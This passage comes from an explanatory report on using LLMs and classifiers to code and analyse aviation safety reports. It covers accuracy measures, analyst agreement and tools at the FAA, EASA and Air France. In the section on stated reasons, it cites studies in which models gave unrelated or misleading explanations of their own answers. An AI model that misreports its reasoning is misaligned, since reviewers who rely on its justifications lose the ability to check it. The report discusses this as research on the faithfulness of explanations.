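Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, used an LLM to look for things that went right. At NASA's Ames Research Center, he ran Llama 3.1 8B on 254,126 ASRS narratives from 1988 to 2024. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than two working years. He chose a model that runs on local computers so airlines could use the method on confidential reports.

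The model was prompted to act as an aviation expert and quote every instance of resilient behaviour, meaning an action that kept a situation safe or made a repeat less likely. The prompt defined four categories and gave two example sentences for each. One example for "anticipate" was a crew planning to carry extra fuel because of reported thunderstorms. The model extracted 146,517 items for "respond", 101,816 for "learn" and 48,359 for "monitor", but only 244 for "anticipate".

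That last figure, about one item per thousand narratives, seems implausibly low given that pilots review weather and fuel before every flight. Pilots may leave routine planning out of their reports, or the model may have missed it. A comparison with experts' labels could have shown which explanation is right, but Matthews does not report one.

He then had the model summarise the quotations as ten themes per category. The lists of quotations were too long for one prompt, so the model summarised them in batches and then combined the summaries. Some themes are specific, such as correcting an altimeter setting. Others, such as "Stay Vigilant and Focused", are too general for a safety office to act on. A few do not describe resilient behaviour. For runway events, one theme under "respond" was failure to follow air traffic control instructions. The model may have confused the event with the response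 to it. Because each theme had passed through several rounds of summary, a reader cannot tell from the list which reports a theme came from.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available, including some that an airline can run itself. A better model might well find more than 244 examples of anticipation, but an office would still need experts to label a sample of narratives to tell how many the model had missed.

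### Inventing hazard scenarios

LLMs can also write reports of events that have not happened. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to help analysts think of dangerous combinations of circumstances. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a crew declaring an emergency. The model then proposes contributing factors, such as icing, darkness and a failed component, and writes a narrative that connects them.

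The study drew on 9,964 ASRS reports and compared three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-3.5. Each set-up produced 200 scenarios. The table shows how many were invalid, for example because they used factors outside the permitted list or ended in the wrong outcome.

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 4% | 47% | 39% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 13% | 23% | 43% |
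| Extra training, instructions only | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Extra training, three examples | 12% | 81% | 81% |

Unlike in the HFACS experiment, extra training on 1,000 past reports mostly made results worse. In many of the failures, the trained model wrote a scenario with a different outcome from the one requested. Because a valid scenario could still be absurd, Mascia and colleagues also measured how closely each one resembled the most similar of 1,993 real reports kept aside for testing. In choosing factors, the best LLM set-up was statistically indistinguishable from older search methods that use no language model, but the LLM added a narrative.

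In a hybrid version, a search algorithm chooses the factors and the LLM writes only the text, which removes invalid combinations. The algorithm favours combinations with precedents. Suppose some past reports link icing with an emergency landing and others link darkness with one, but no report links all three. Each factor has a precedent on its own but the pair has none, so the combination scores 1 out of 2. The score does not estimate how likely the event is, because it counts one precedent the same as a thousand.

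Each scenario links to the most similar real reports, which is what "traceable" means in the title. The linked reports come from the held-out test set, so they show that something similar has happened but are not the sources the model used to build the scenario. Measuring realism by similarity also works against the method's purpose. A plausible event that nobody has yet reported would score poorly, so an expert has to judge such cases.

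### The FAA's mapping method

The FAA is researching a method that replaces one broad prompt with many narrow ones. The United States presented the method to a regional ICAO safety meeting in Bangkok in November 2024, in a paper that ICAO published as *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024).

The method starts from a precursor-barrier model, a branching diagram of how an accident can develop. Precursors are undesired states along the way, such as an aircraft on a runway without clearance. Barriers are the controls that should stop the sequence, such as a controller who notices the aircraft. Experts can trace a report's path through the diagram by hand, but the FAA says that doing so for thousands of reports takes more money and staff than it normally has. With an LLM, the work goes as follows:

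1. The developers write true/false statements for each node, meaning each precursor and barrier. A statement must be specific and make sense on its own, with acronyms spelled out and jargon explained.
2. They compare the statements on neighbouring branches to find gaps and overlaps. They also try them on many reports and several LLMs, and revise the wording until the answers come close to experts' decisions.
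3. For each new report, the tool puts the statements to the LLM one after another and follows the most likely path through the diagram.
4. The LLM writes a justification for every answer, so that an expert can review the path.
5. The tool repeats this for many reports and counts how often each node occurs.

Applied to the captain's report, four invented statements might produce this:

| Statement | Answer | Justification |
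|---|---|---|
| An aircraft passed a runway holding line without clearance. | True | The controller told the crew to hold short, but they taxied over the line. |
| The flight crew misheard an instruction from air traffic control. | True | The captain heard "cross rwy 27". |
| An air traffic controller detected the error and corrected it. | ? | The report does not mention this. |
| The flight crew detected the conflict and stopped the aircraft. | True | The first officer saw an aircraft about to land, and the captain stopped. |

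Each such path explains one event, but analysts can combine thousands of them to find which precursors are most common, which barriers most often catch them, and what share of events ended in each way, across the whole archive instead of a sample. If many reports reach the same node with a shared feature that the diagram lacks, analysts can add a branch for it. The FAA then wants to search data from normal flights for the common precursors, where it could also see how often the barriers worked. Reports alone cannot show that rate, because crews file them mainly when something has gone wrong.

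Small error rates can distort these counts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports involve a truck on a runway, and the LLM recognises 90 of them but also answers "true" for 2% of the other 9,900. The node then has 288 reports, nearly three times the real number, and more than two thirds of them were put there wrongly. Errors also add up along a path. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a path of six answers is entirely right only 74% of the time.

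### The FAA's two checks

The FAA first tests the mapping tool on synthetic reports. A second LLM-powered tool receives a path through the diagram and writes a realistic report of an event that would follow that path. The developers can vary the report's length, severity, location and amount of jargon. The mapping tool then processes the report, and the developers review any case in which its path differs from the original.

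This test is an easy way to find badly worded statements, and it can cover rare paths with few real reports. But an LLM writing from a known path will tend to mention every step, while a tired captain leaves some out. The two tools may also share a mistake. For example, if both treat an aircraft as a vehicle, the path will come back unchanged and the result will count as a success. Synthetic reports also cannot contain events missing from the diagram, because they are generated from it. A high score would therefore show that the two tools are consistent with each other, but not how well the mapping works on reports written by people.

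The second check does use judgement, because experts review a random sample of the LLM's paths and justifications, and the developers use their comments to improve the tool. But the experts see the LLM's answer before forming their own, which may influence them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment on this effect, in which 410 paid online workers labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the LLM's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the LLM, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. Aviation experts may be harder to sway, which the FAA could test by having some of them map the same reports without seeing the LLM's answers.

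The paper to ICAO describes "significant improvements in efficiency, consistency, and transparency" but gives no accuracy figures from either check. It also does not name the LLMs, so people outside the project cannot compare them with current ones.

### Pitfalls the FAA found

Some errors came from ordinary words with a narrower meaning in aviation. When asked about vehicles on the runway, LLMs counted aircraft, and when asked about people on the runway, they counted people inside vehicles. A truck on the runway is a different hazard from an aircraft and has different barriers against it. The FAA's remedy is more precise wording, such as "a ground vehicle, other than an aircraft, was on the runway". Someone who knows how pilots and controllers write has to anticipate these confusions or find them in testing.

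A less visible error can occur when a report omits a fact. The captain does not say whether the controller noticed the aircraft crossing the line, and he may not know. An LLM that has to answer true or false may choose "false", which records the controller as a barrier that failed. Across hundreds of pilots' reports, controllers would seem to miss far more errors than they do, and the FAA might spend money on the wrong barrier. The paper warns analysts about such assumptions. Allowing a third answer, "not stated", would help, provided that analysts exclude those reports when calculating how often a barrier fails.

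The FAA also wants the tool to give the same result every time it processes the same report with the same statements. It cannot guarantee this with a commercial LLM, because the supplier may change the model without warning. A trend could then shift because of a model update even though nothing had changed at the airports. The FAA recommends that organisations host a model whose version they control, even if it is not the best available.

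### Do the stated reasons show how the model decided?

According to the FAA, the justifications give reviewers "clear insights into the LLM's reasoning process", but a justification can be a good argument for a label without showing how the LLM chose it. For example, "The captain heard 'cross rwy 27'" is a good argument for "misheard an instruction", and a reviewer can confirm it in the report. But the LLM may have answered "true" because most runway incursions in its training data involved a misheard instruction, and it could have written the same sentence afterwards. The Air France tool described earlier displayed the weights that produced its answer, whereas an LLM's justification is more text from the same model, with no guarantee that it describes the calculation behind the label.

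Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure the connection. If a stated reason reflects how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each answer and explanation. Other models then tried to predict the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

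gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. However, 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening to justify letting a car hit four men, then chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

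Other evidence is less favourable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the working notes of three openly available models. When asked why their answers had changed, the models often gave unrelated reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that an LLM can give different answers and explanations when it processes the same input twice, which makes it hard to tell what a single explanation accounts for.

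None of these experiments used aviation reports, but an analyst could adapt the method of Mayne and colleagues. Suppose the tool marks "misheard an instruction" as true and cites the words "I heard cross rwy 27". The analyst deletes that sentence and runs the report again. If the answer is still "true", it did not depend on the cited words, and the tool may also answer "true" for other reports in which nobody misheard anything.

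## How accurate are the classifiers, and what limits their accuracy?

A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to label. In 2022 Jonk and colleagues, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the University of Amsterdam, trained the same kind of BERT classifier for two tasks. On Canadian reports, with 27 occurrence categories such as "bird strike", the category the classifier scored highest was correct 88% of the time. On ASRS reports, with 12 human factors such as "confusion", the factor it scored highest was correct 67% of the time. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap is still informative because both tasks used the same kind of model.

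### Occurrence categories and human factors

The classifier scores every category for each report, so the categories can be ranked. The table gives results for 42,446 Canadian reports and 5,937 ASRS reports that were not used to train the classifiers.

| Measure | Canadian occurrence categories | ASRS human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Top category is correct | 88% | 67% |
| At least one correct category in the top two | 95% | 80% |
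| At least one correct category in the top five | 99% | 92% |
| Share of the true categories that are in the top two | 92% | 53% |
| Share of the true categories that are in the top five | 98% | 81% |
| Every category right (exact match) | 70% | 20% |

Some of these measures are lenient. If a report had two true labels, a program that picked five of the 12 human factors at random would include at least one of them 68% of the time, so 92% is less impressive than it looks.

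Exact match counts a report as correct only if the labels above the threshold are exactly the analyst's, with none missing or added. If a classifier gave the tired captain's report "runway incursion" and "fatigue" but missed "communication breakdown", the report would count as a failure, just like one with every label wrong. A classifier for 12 human factors also has to make 12 yes-or-no decisions per report. If each were right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be right in only 20% of reports. By the same rough calculation, the Canadian figure of 70% corresponds to 98.7% per decision.

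Jonk and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Each ASRS report has more labels, and human factors are harder to tell apart than occurrence categories. The people involved write the ASRS reports themselves, whereas 80% of the Canadian ones come from NAV CANADA, the country's air navigation service provider. Analysts may also disagree about human factors, which would add some randomness to the labels. Rare categories are only part of the explanation, because exact match rose only to about 30% when the team counted just the human factors with more than 1,000 reports. The Canadian classifier also had three times as many training reports. Because all of these differed at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

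### Topics and generated causes

The same team built a 40-topic model from 54,410 NTSB accident reports. A topic passed if a safety analyst could name a single concept from its ten most probable words, and 32 of the 40 did. The team then read 65 randomly chosen reports to check whether the topics assigned to them fitted. The top topic fitted 70.8% of the reports, though with so few reports the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 80%. Of the top three topics for each report, only 46.2% fitted. Jonk and colleagues concluded that the method suits a first look at an archive but is too unreliable for matching causes to effects.

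A third experiment trained BART, a text-generating model, to write the NTSB's short statement of probable cause from the rest of the report. On average, 49% of the words in the NTSB's statement also appeared in the generated one, but shared words are weak evidence that the content is right. In one case, the NTSB gave the cause as an unexplained loss of left braking, which led to a loss of directional control. The generated version began with "The pilot's inability to maintain directional control" and mentioned the brake afterwards. It kept most of the facts, but an analyst reading quickly might code the accident as pilot error.

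### How an average can hide a failure

F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. A classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary mean of the two is 55%. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With several categories, there are two common ways to average. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 reports with these invented results:

| Category | True reports | Found (TP) | Missed (FN) | Wrongly labelled (FP) | F1 |
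|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strike | 500 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Runway incursion | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Fuel contamination | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.17 |

The micro-averaged F1, calculated from the combined counts for all categories, is 0.92. The macro average, the unweighted mean of the three F1 scores, is 0.64. Publishing only the micro average would hide the fact that the classifier misses nine out of ten cases of fuel contamination. Accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are right, is even less informative. It is 99% for fuel contamination, the same score a program would get by never assigning the label.

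The choice of average can also change which model scores best. In the experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues on human-factors codes, the small Llama model they had trained had the highest micro F1, at 0.59, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.55 and GPT-5-mini at 0.51. But its macro F1 was only 0.30, while the other two each scored 0.37. The training had apparently helped most with the common codes, even though the training set contained 100 examples of every code. An airline mainly interested in catching unusual human factors might have been better off with either of the other two models.

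A weakness of macro averages is that a category with very few examples counts as much as any other. The reference data in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* contain 1,285 events but only nine "contributing factors", and each category makes up one eighth of the macro F1. Finding or missing a couple of those nine could move the average noticeably. A safety office therefore needs the score for each category and the number of test reports it is based on.

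### How the test affects the score

Sixty coded reports per category can be enough to train an accurate classifier if the categories are easy to tell apart. In *Classifying Aviation Safety Reports*, New and Wallace (2025) trained BERT to sort reports from a university flight-training programme into three categories (events related to pilot skill, airspace and mechanical problems). They tried training sets of 20 to 60 reports per category and repeated each test 30 times. With 60 per category, the macro F1 was consistently above 0.90, even when they mixed in "distractors", reports that resembled the three kinds of event but belonged to none of them. The difference in results between 50 and 60 reports could have been due to chance, so 60 is not a sharp limit.

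The test conditions were favourable. New and Wallace chose categories that differed fundamentally and had plenty of examples, left out narratives shorter than 25 words, and held calibration sessions so that their experts would code consistently. Each test contained 20 reports from each category, whereas most reports in a real queue fall outside any given category. In the previous section's invented example of trucks on a runway, the LLM found 90% of the true cases and wrongly labelled 2% of the rest, so fewer than a third of its labels were correct. With the same error rates on a test of 20 such reports and 40 others, about 96% of its labels would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.93, compared with 0.46 in the queue.

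Classifiers also identify the phase of flight fairly well, probably because reporters often name it outright. Nanyonga, Wasswa and Wild (2025), in *Aviation Safety Enhancement via NLP & Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of neural network on 50,778 records from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The most accurate was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order and can retain information from early in the text. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a simpler network of the same family. They also cite an earlier result of about 68% on NTSB reports with seven phases, and compare it with the 14% expected from random guessing. Always choosing the most common phase would be a tougher comparison, since accidents are not spread evenly over a flight.

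*Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Aviation Safety Incidents* (2025) tested how well software could sort 53,273 of the bureau's records by injury level: nil, minor, serious or fatal. An LSTM reached 99.01% accuracy, although it did less well on minor injuries. Most occurrences injure nobody, so a classifier can be highly accurate overall and still be poor at recognising the few injuries. BERT scored 1.00 on every measure in every class. That could happen if the text states who was hurt, but a perfect score is also a reason to check whether near-identical records ended up in both the training and test sets. In either case, the score is little guide to how BERT would do on a category that takes judgement.

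Reported accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Project AVIAN-S* (Hinson, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 89–97% on human factors in ASRS reports, far above the 67% in the Dutch study. The team had coded 17,386 reports by hand, with an average of 3.55 factors each. But an answer counted as correct if the right factor was among the program's nine best guesses. The program also received only excerpts of about 25 words that an analyst had already picked out as evidence for a factor, while the full narratives averaged about 400 words. In daily use, finding that evidence would be a large part of the work.

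Accuracy is limited when the text lacks the information needed to classify it. Ihshaish and colleagues tested this on 5,792 repairs of a cockpit display unit at GE Aerospace. They predicted which assembly the workshop would replace, using one of three texts: the customer's complaint, the technician's report or the repair record. The labels came from parts records, so they did not depend on anyone's reading of the text. Macro F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 depending on the text. Switching from the customer's complaint to the technician's report, which was written after diagnosis, raised macro F1 by 0.46, much more than any change of model did. A captain's report filed soon after landing may have the same limitation as the customer's complaint, because the captain may not yet know why something failed.

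### Trained classifiers compared with LLMs

A safety office choosing between a trained classifier and an LLM would want both tested on the same reports. The experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues comes close, but it compared LLMs only with each other, not with an ordinary classifier such as BERT. Studies from 2026 in other fields give some idea of how the two might compare.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared LLMs with trained classifiers on descriptions of violent attacks. For bombings, the LLM Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 without any examples, almost the same as a trained classifier's 0.96. For attacks coded "unknown", the LLMs scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the trained classifiers reached 0.61 and 0.65. The word "bomb" is an obvious clue to a bombing, but only the past decisions of a particular database's coders show when they choose "unknown". The Australian flight-phase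 data include a similar leftover category, "others".

In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), two open models rated the severity of 2,000 software bug reports. Without fine-tuning, both put well over half of the reports in the "minor" class. Their macro F1 scores were 0.22 and 0.16 higher with fine-tuning, though some of the gain may have come from other differences between the set-ups. Neither fine-tuned model could reliably find the "critical" reports, which a safety office would care about most.

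Keyword rules can also be hard to beat. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) used police narratives of 4,194 fatal road crashes, averaging 35 words each. GPT-5.5 agreed with the official codes 38.5% of the time, and a keyword program 57.1%. However, GPT-5.5 answered in only 43% of cases, and the study scored each abstention as a disagreement. This implies that nearly nine in ten of its answers matched the official codes. The keyword program often filled gaps with the most common answer, which works well when, say, 97.9% of crashes happen outside road works. For aviation reports, a blank is usually more useful than a default, because a person can then look for the missing fact elsewhere.

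Newer LLMs would probably do better on all three tasks. But they still cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and they need examples or a written rule to learn how a particular office uses "unknown".

### How analysts' disagreement limits accuracy

Developers train and test classifiers on analysts' labels, so errors in the labels can make a classifier less accurate and also distort the measurement of its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports really involve fatigue. The analysts code 80 of them correctly, miss 20, and wrongly add the code to 20 others. A flawless classifier would then appear to have a precision and recall of only 80%. A classifier could score higher only by reproducing some of the analysts' mistakes, which it might learn to do if the mistakes follow a pattern, for example if one analyst codes every long duty day as fatigue.

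The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is how often analysts give the same answer, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two analysts read the same 100 reports and decide whether each involves fatigue:

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 15 | 5 |
| First analyst: no | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 reports, so the observed agreement Pₒ is 0.85. The first analyst says yes to 20% of the reports and the second to 25%. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and both no 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75). The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.65. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

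κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual verbal scale, in which 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial".

The second analyst can also be scored like a classifier, with the first analyst's labels as the correct answers. This gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 0.67. A program with an F1 of 0.67 on these reports would agree with the first analyst as well as a human colleague does, so a target of 0.90 would make little sense until the analysts agreed on what counts as fatigue.

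When a category is rare, agreement can be high even though kappa is low. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people sorted 300 records of how organisations responded to AI failures. They agreed on 97% of the records for one category, which both assigned to one record and neither assigned to 290. They disagreed on the other nine, so kappa was just 0.17.

### Measured agreement on aviation reports

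The SmolLM2 study used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more people, to assess how well its three reviewers agreed before any discussion on whether each of 232 NTSB narratives contained anything in a given category.

| Category | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Technical factor | 91% | 0.86 |
| Human factor | 84% | 0.77 |
| Hazard | 70% | 0.49 |
| Environmental factor | 59% | 0.46 |
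| Event | 94% | 0.05 |

The figure for events is very low because almost every narrative contains an event, which leaves hardly any room to do better than chance. Agreement on human factors was good, but the question was so broad that two reviewers who both found a human factor might have had different ones in mind.

Agreement was much worse when people had to choose specific codes. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 naval aviators each coded one of two real accidents using a military version of HFACS with 147 detailed codes. They were training to be safety officers and had practised with the system for two hours. They mostly agreed on which codes did not apply. For the aeroplane accident, at least half of them chose each of seven codes, but none of the seven reached O'Connor's standard for substantial agreement. For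 example, 71% chose "Checklist error" and 29% rejected it, which scores 0.16 on his reliability scale, where an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 1. Two experts had settled on 21 codes for the same accident, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only six.

More expertise did not necessarily improve agreement. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists coded 14 military incident reports, and consensus was similarly low in both groups. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), Ergai, Cohen and colleagues studied 125 safety professionals in various industries and judged the system reliable, but found that training and sticking to its original framework affected the result. A review, *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and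 Classification System* (2015), also found higher reliability with more training and fewer departures from the framework. O'Connor's version had added the 147 detailed codes to that framework, which may explain much of the difference in results. An organisation can therefore raise the limit on accuracy by merging codes that its analysts cannot tell apart and by training the analysts together.

Jonk and colleagues thought disagreement between annotators was a likely cause of the low exact match on ASRS reports, but they did not measure it. Without a kappa for those labels, we cannot tell how far a better model could raise exact match above 20%.

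### Which tasks the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for using classifiers to suggest common occurrence categories to an analyst. On the Canadian reports, the two highest-scoring categories included 92% of the true ones, so an analyst could usually choose from two suggestions instead of 27 categories. Coding such reports without an analyst's check is harder to justify, because 30% of them had at least one wrong or missing label.

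Counts used to track trends can be useful despite some classification errors. In the invented example with three categories, the classifier misses 25 bird strikes but also raises 25 false alarms, so its total of 500 is correct. For fuel contamination, however, it counts two cases instead of ten. A safety office can use automatic counts for a category if it has checked that misses and false alarms roughly cancel out, and repeats the check when reports or operations change.

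For human factors, the evidence supports using a classifier to find reports for someone to read, but not to produce statistics by itself. The classifier's top two suggestions included only about half of the true ASRS labels, and a rise in reports labelled "confusion" could reflect a change in how analysts or software apply the label. Causes inferred from topic models call for similar caution.

The results give little reason to rely on a classifier to find rare, serious events, and even less to rely on one to find hazards that nobody has categorised yet. New and Wallace acknowledge that a classifier trained on known categories cannot identify such hazards.

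## Who uses automated report analysis, and for which decisions?

Some companies and authorities were already using classifiers on safety reports in 2016, according to Tanguy and colleagues. Ten years later, about 240 aviation professionals met in Brussels to discuss AI in operational safety. According to Flight Safety Foundation's report on the meeting, *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), participants mostly discussed how to introduce AI safely into work such as occurrence analysis, and no longer asked whether it had a role there.

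Few users have published details of what their software does. Many tools in the research literature are prototypes that researchers tested on old reports, and no one acted on the output. For other tools, the only public evidence is an announcement.

It also matters how much depends on the output. The table lists seven uses, starting with those where a person can most easily correct a mistake. The example outputs for the tired captain's report are invented.

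| Use | Possible output | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting codes | "Runway incursion" and "fatigue", for an analyst to accept or change | The analyst accepts a wrong code |
| Removing duplicates | A link to the controller's report of the same event | Two separate events become one record |
| Routing to a department | A copy for the team that plans crew rosters | The people who could fix the problem never see the report |
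| Ranking by urgency | A place near the top of the queue | A serious report waits for days |
| Finding similar events | Four earlier reports from the same holding point | The office treats a recurring problem as a one-off |
| Counting trends | One more runway incursion in the monthly total | Money goes to the wrong hazard |
| Proposing a risk class | A high score for a possible runway collision | A serious hazard gets little attention |

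The order is approximate because some outputs feed into others. A wrong code that nobody corrects will also distort a trend.

### Suggesting codes

Air France's early tool for coding safety reports is the best-documented airline example. The airline's taxonomy was demanding. It was based on a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and the accidents it could lead to on the right, and some fields had more than 200 possible values. CFH/Safety Data's software analysed the narratives and suggested values, which went back into the airline's database in batches for its experts to use. In 2012 the company and the airline were still testing the tool.

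Pimm and colleagues also ran the tool on 1,900 reports that analysts had already coded. Its suggestion matched the analysts' code in 71% of cases, differed in 26% and was missing in 3%. They proposed that experts recheck the last two groups, about 550 reports, because a mismatch might reveal a coding error and a missing suggestion might mean that the narrative was too short or unclear. This is a sensible way to choose reports for review, but they do not report how often the tool was right when its suggestion differed from the analyst's code. The matching codes could also be wrong, since the tool may have learned the analysts' habitual mistakes.

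The tool did well on some codes. For example, it correctly suggested "flight crew incapacitation" in 85% of cases. Pimm and colleagues thought experts could trust it with such codes and spend their time on harder reports. But if the other 15% were misses, about one in seven cases of a pilot becoming unfit to fly would go uncounted.

EASA has broader plans. It acts as the authority for organisations that it oversees directly, including aircraft designers, manufacturers and foreign maintenance companies. Its staff code each report, allocate it to experts for review or investigation, and update the record when more information arrives. Powel described three software modules that would take over parts of this work:

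| Module | Planned output | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| A: information extraction | Topics, a summary, a reformatted narrative and values for the mandatory fields | Late 2025 |
| B: record updating | Differences between a new report and the existing record, with proposed changes | Late 2025 |
| C: risk classification | A proposed accident type, potential loss of life and barriers | Mid-2025 |

These were targets, and the models were still being trained, so the presentation is evidence that a project was under way, but not that it had produced a working system with results. EASA expected its staff to remain involved, though less than before, and planned to retrain the models on their feedback. Powel also hoped for more detailed coding, because software can add extra codes in almost no time.

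Once the modules are ready, EASA intends to offer them to all its member states. This could make coding more consistent across Europe, but it could also repeat the same error in every country. If analysts in different countries misjudge fatigue in different ways, some of their errors cancel out in the European total. But if every country uses a model that fails to detect fatigue, the total will be too low, and no country's figures will differ noticeably from the others.

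Staff in China still classified all civil aviation safety oversight reports by hand when Xu, Gan and colleagues (2024) wrote *Hazard Analysis for Massive Civil Aviation Safety Oversight Reports Using Text Classification*. These reports are short descriptions of abnormal events found during safety oversight, not pilots' accounts of flights. Xu and colleagues built a dataset of the reports, on which their classifier outperformed existing methods. They see automatic classification as a basic part of a future "intelligent" oversight system.

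Suppliers have also sponsored prototypes. With Boeing's support, the students Whyte, Liu and Chen built a tool that sorted ASRS reports into eight common occurrence categories with 90% accuracy (*Using Data Mining/Machine Learning to Auto-categorize ASRS Database*, 2020). They left a graphical interface and support for other databases for future work, so Boeing's sponsorship doesn't show that its safety staff used the tool.

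### Removing duplicates and updating records

A captain and a controller may both report the same runway incursion, and an authority that counts both reports will overstate the number of incursions. ASRS staff combine such reports by hand. EASA's module B would do the related but easier job of comparing a follow-up report with the record it updates. If the captain's airline later reported that the sign at the holding point was unlit, the module would highlight the new fact and propose a change to the coded fields, and a member of staff would decide whether to accept the change.

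Matching two people's reports of the same event is harder, because they may use different words and disagree about what happened. If two incursions occur at the same airport on the same night, a wrong match could hide one of them. The Brussels forum's report advises organisations to keep the original reports alongside any AI-generated summary or classification, which would let an analyst separate reports that were wrongly merged.

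### Routing and ranking by urgency

None of EASA's three modules assigns reports to particular experts. The most detailed example of sorting reports by urgency is the flight-school classifier from the previous section, built to help analysts find serious events sooner. Safety offices usually handle reports in the order they arrive, according to *Classifying Aviation Safety Reports*, so a serious one can sit unread behind routine ones. The classifier ran on a single gaming laptop, which suggests that even a small operator could keep its reports on its own computers. But it remained a prototype. The organisation that supplied the reports took no part in the research, and nobody measured whether analysts reached serious reports any sooner.

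The classifier also sorted reports by type of event, not urgency. A "mechanical" report could describe a broken reading light or an engine fire, so an office would have to decide which types to read first or train a classifier on urgency.

When software moves some reports to the front of the queue, the others wait longer. Suppose an office has 300 unread reports and receives and reads 50 a day, so a new report waits six days. If software sends ten of each day's arrivals to the front, the office gets through only 40 of the older reports a day. A serious report that the software overlooks then waits seven and a half days. The office could limit this harm by having someone skim every new report on the day it arrives.

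### Finding similar events

CFH/Safety Data's similarity search linked two reports in a public database about children who fell from the boarding stairs of aircraft of the same make and model. One child fell over the banister from the father's arms and broke an arm. Two such events would hardly show up in a trend chart, and a taxonomy is unlikely to have a code for them, but seeing the reports together might lead someone to inspect the banister. Pimm and colleagues give the pair as an example of what the search can find and do not report any change to the stairs.

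FAA analysts can now query safety data in ordinary language using "Ask ASIP", an LLM-based assistant in the Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP), the agency's internal system for safety management. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, introduces the assistant but gives no figures for its accuracy.

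An analyst can discard an irrelevant report that a search returns, but a relevant report that the search missed is much harder to notice. For example, if an analyst asks whether other crews have crossed the same line and the assistant wrongly finds none, the airport may not check the sign.

### Counting trends and finding patterns

The FAA's largest project is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which it has run with the industry since 2007 to study patterns across many flights. More than 200 operators contribute data with identifying details removed, including voluntary safety reports and recordings from routine flights. The new version, ASIAS 3.0, shares its AI infrastructure with ASIP, which serves only the FAA.

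The software flags anomalies and calculates risk measures, including indicators that a safety barrier may be close to failing. FAA analysts and joint groups such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team then study the flagged problems and consider what to do. The FAA has also moved its public ASIAS site to the new technology, and users can search several safety databases there at once.

The conference paper credits ASIAS with "dramatically improving the safety of commercial flight", but that refers to the whole programme since 2007 and doesn't show what the new AI tools have added. It also says that language processing "can be deployed" on millions of voluntary reports and maintenance logs, without saying how much of this the FAA already does. An FAA spokesperson discussing a review of helicopter routes told Fox News that the agency was using language modelling to scan incident reports. The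 FAA's method for mapping reports onto precursors and barriers was still research when ICAO published the paper on it in November 2024.

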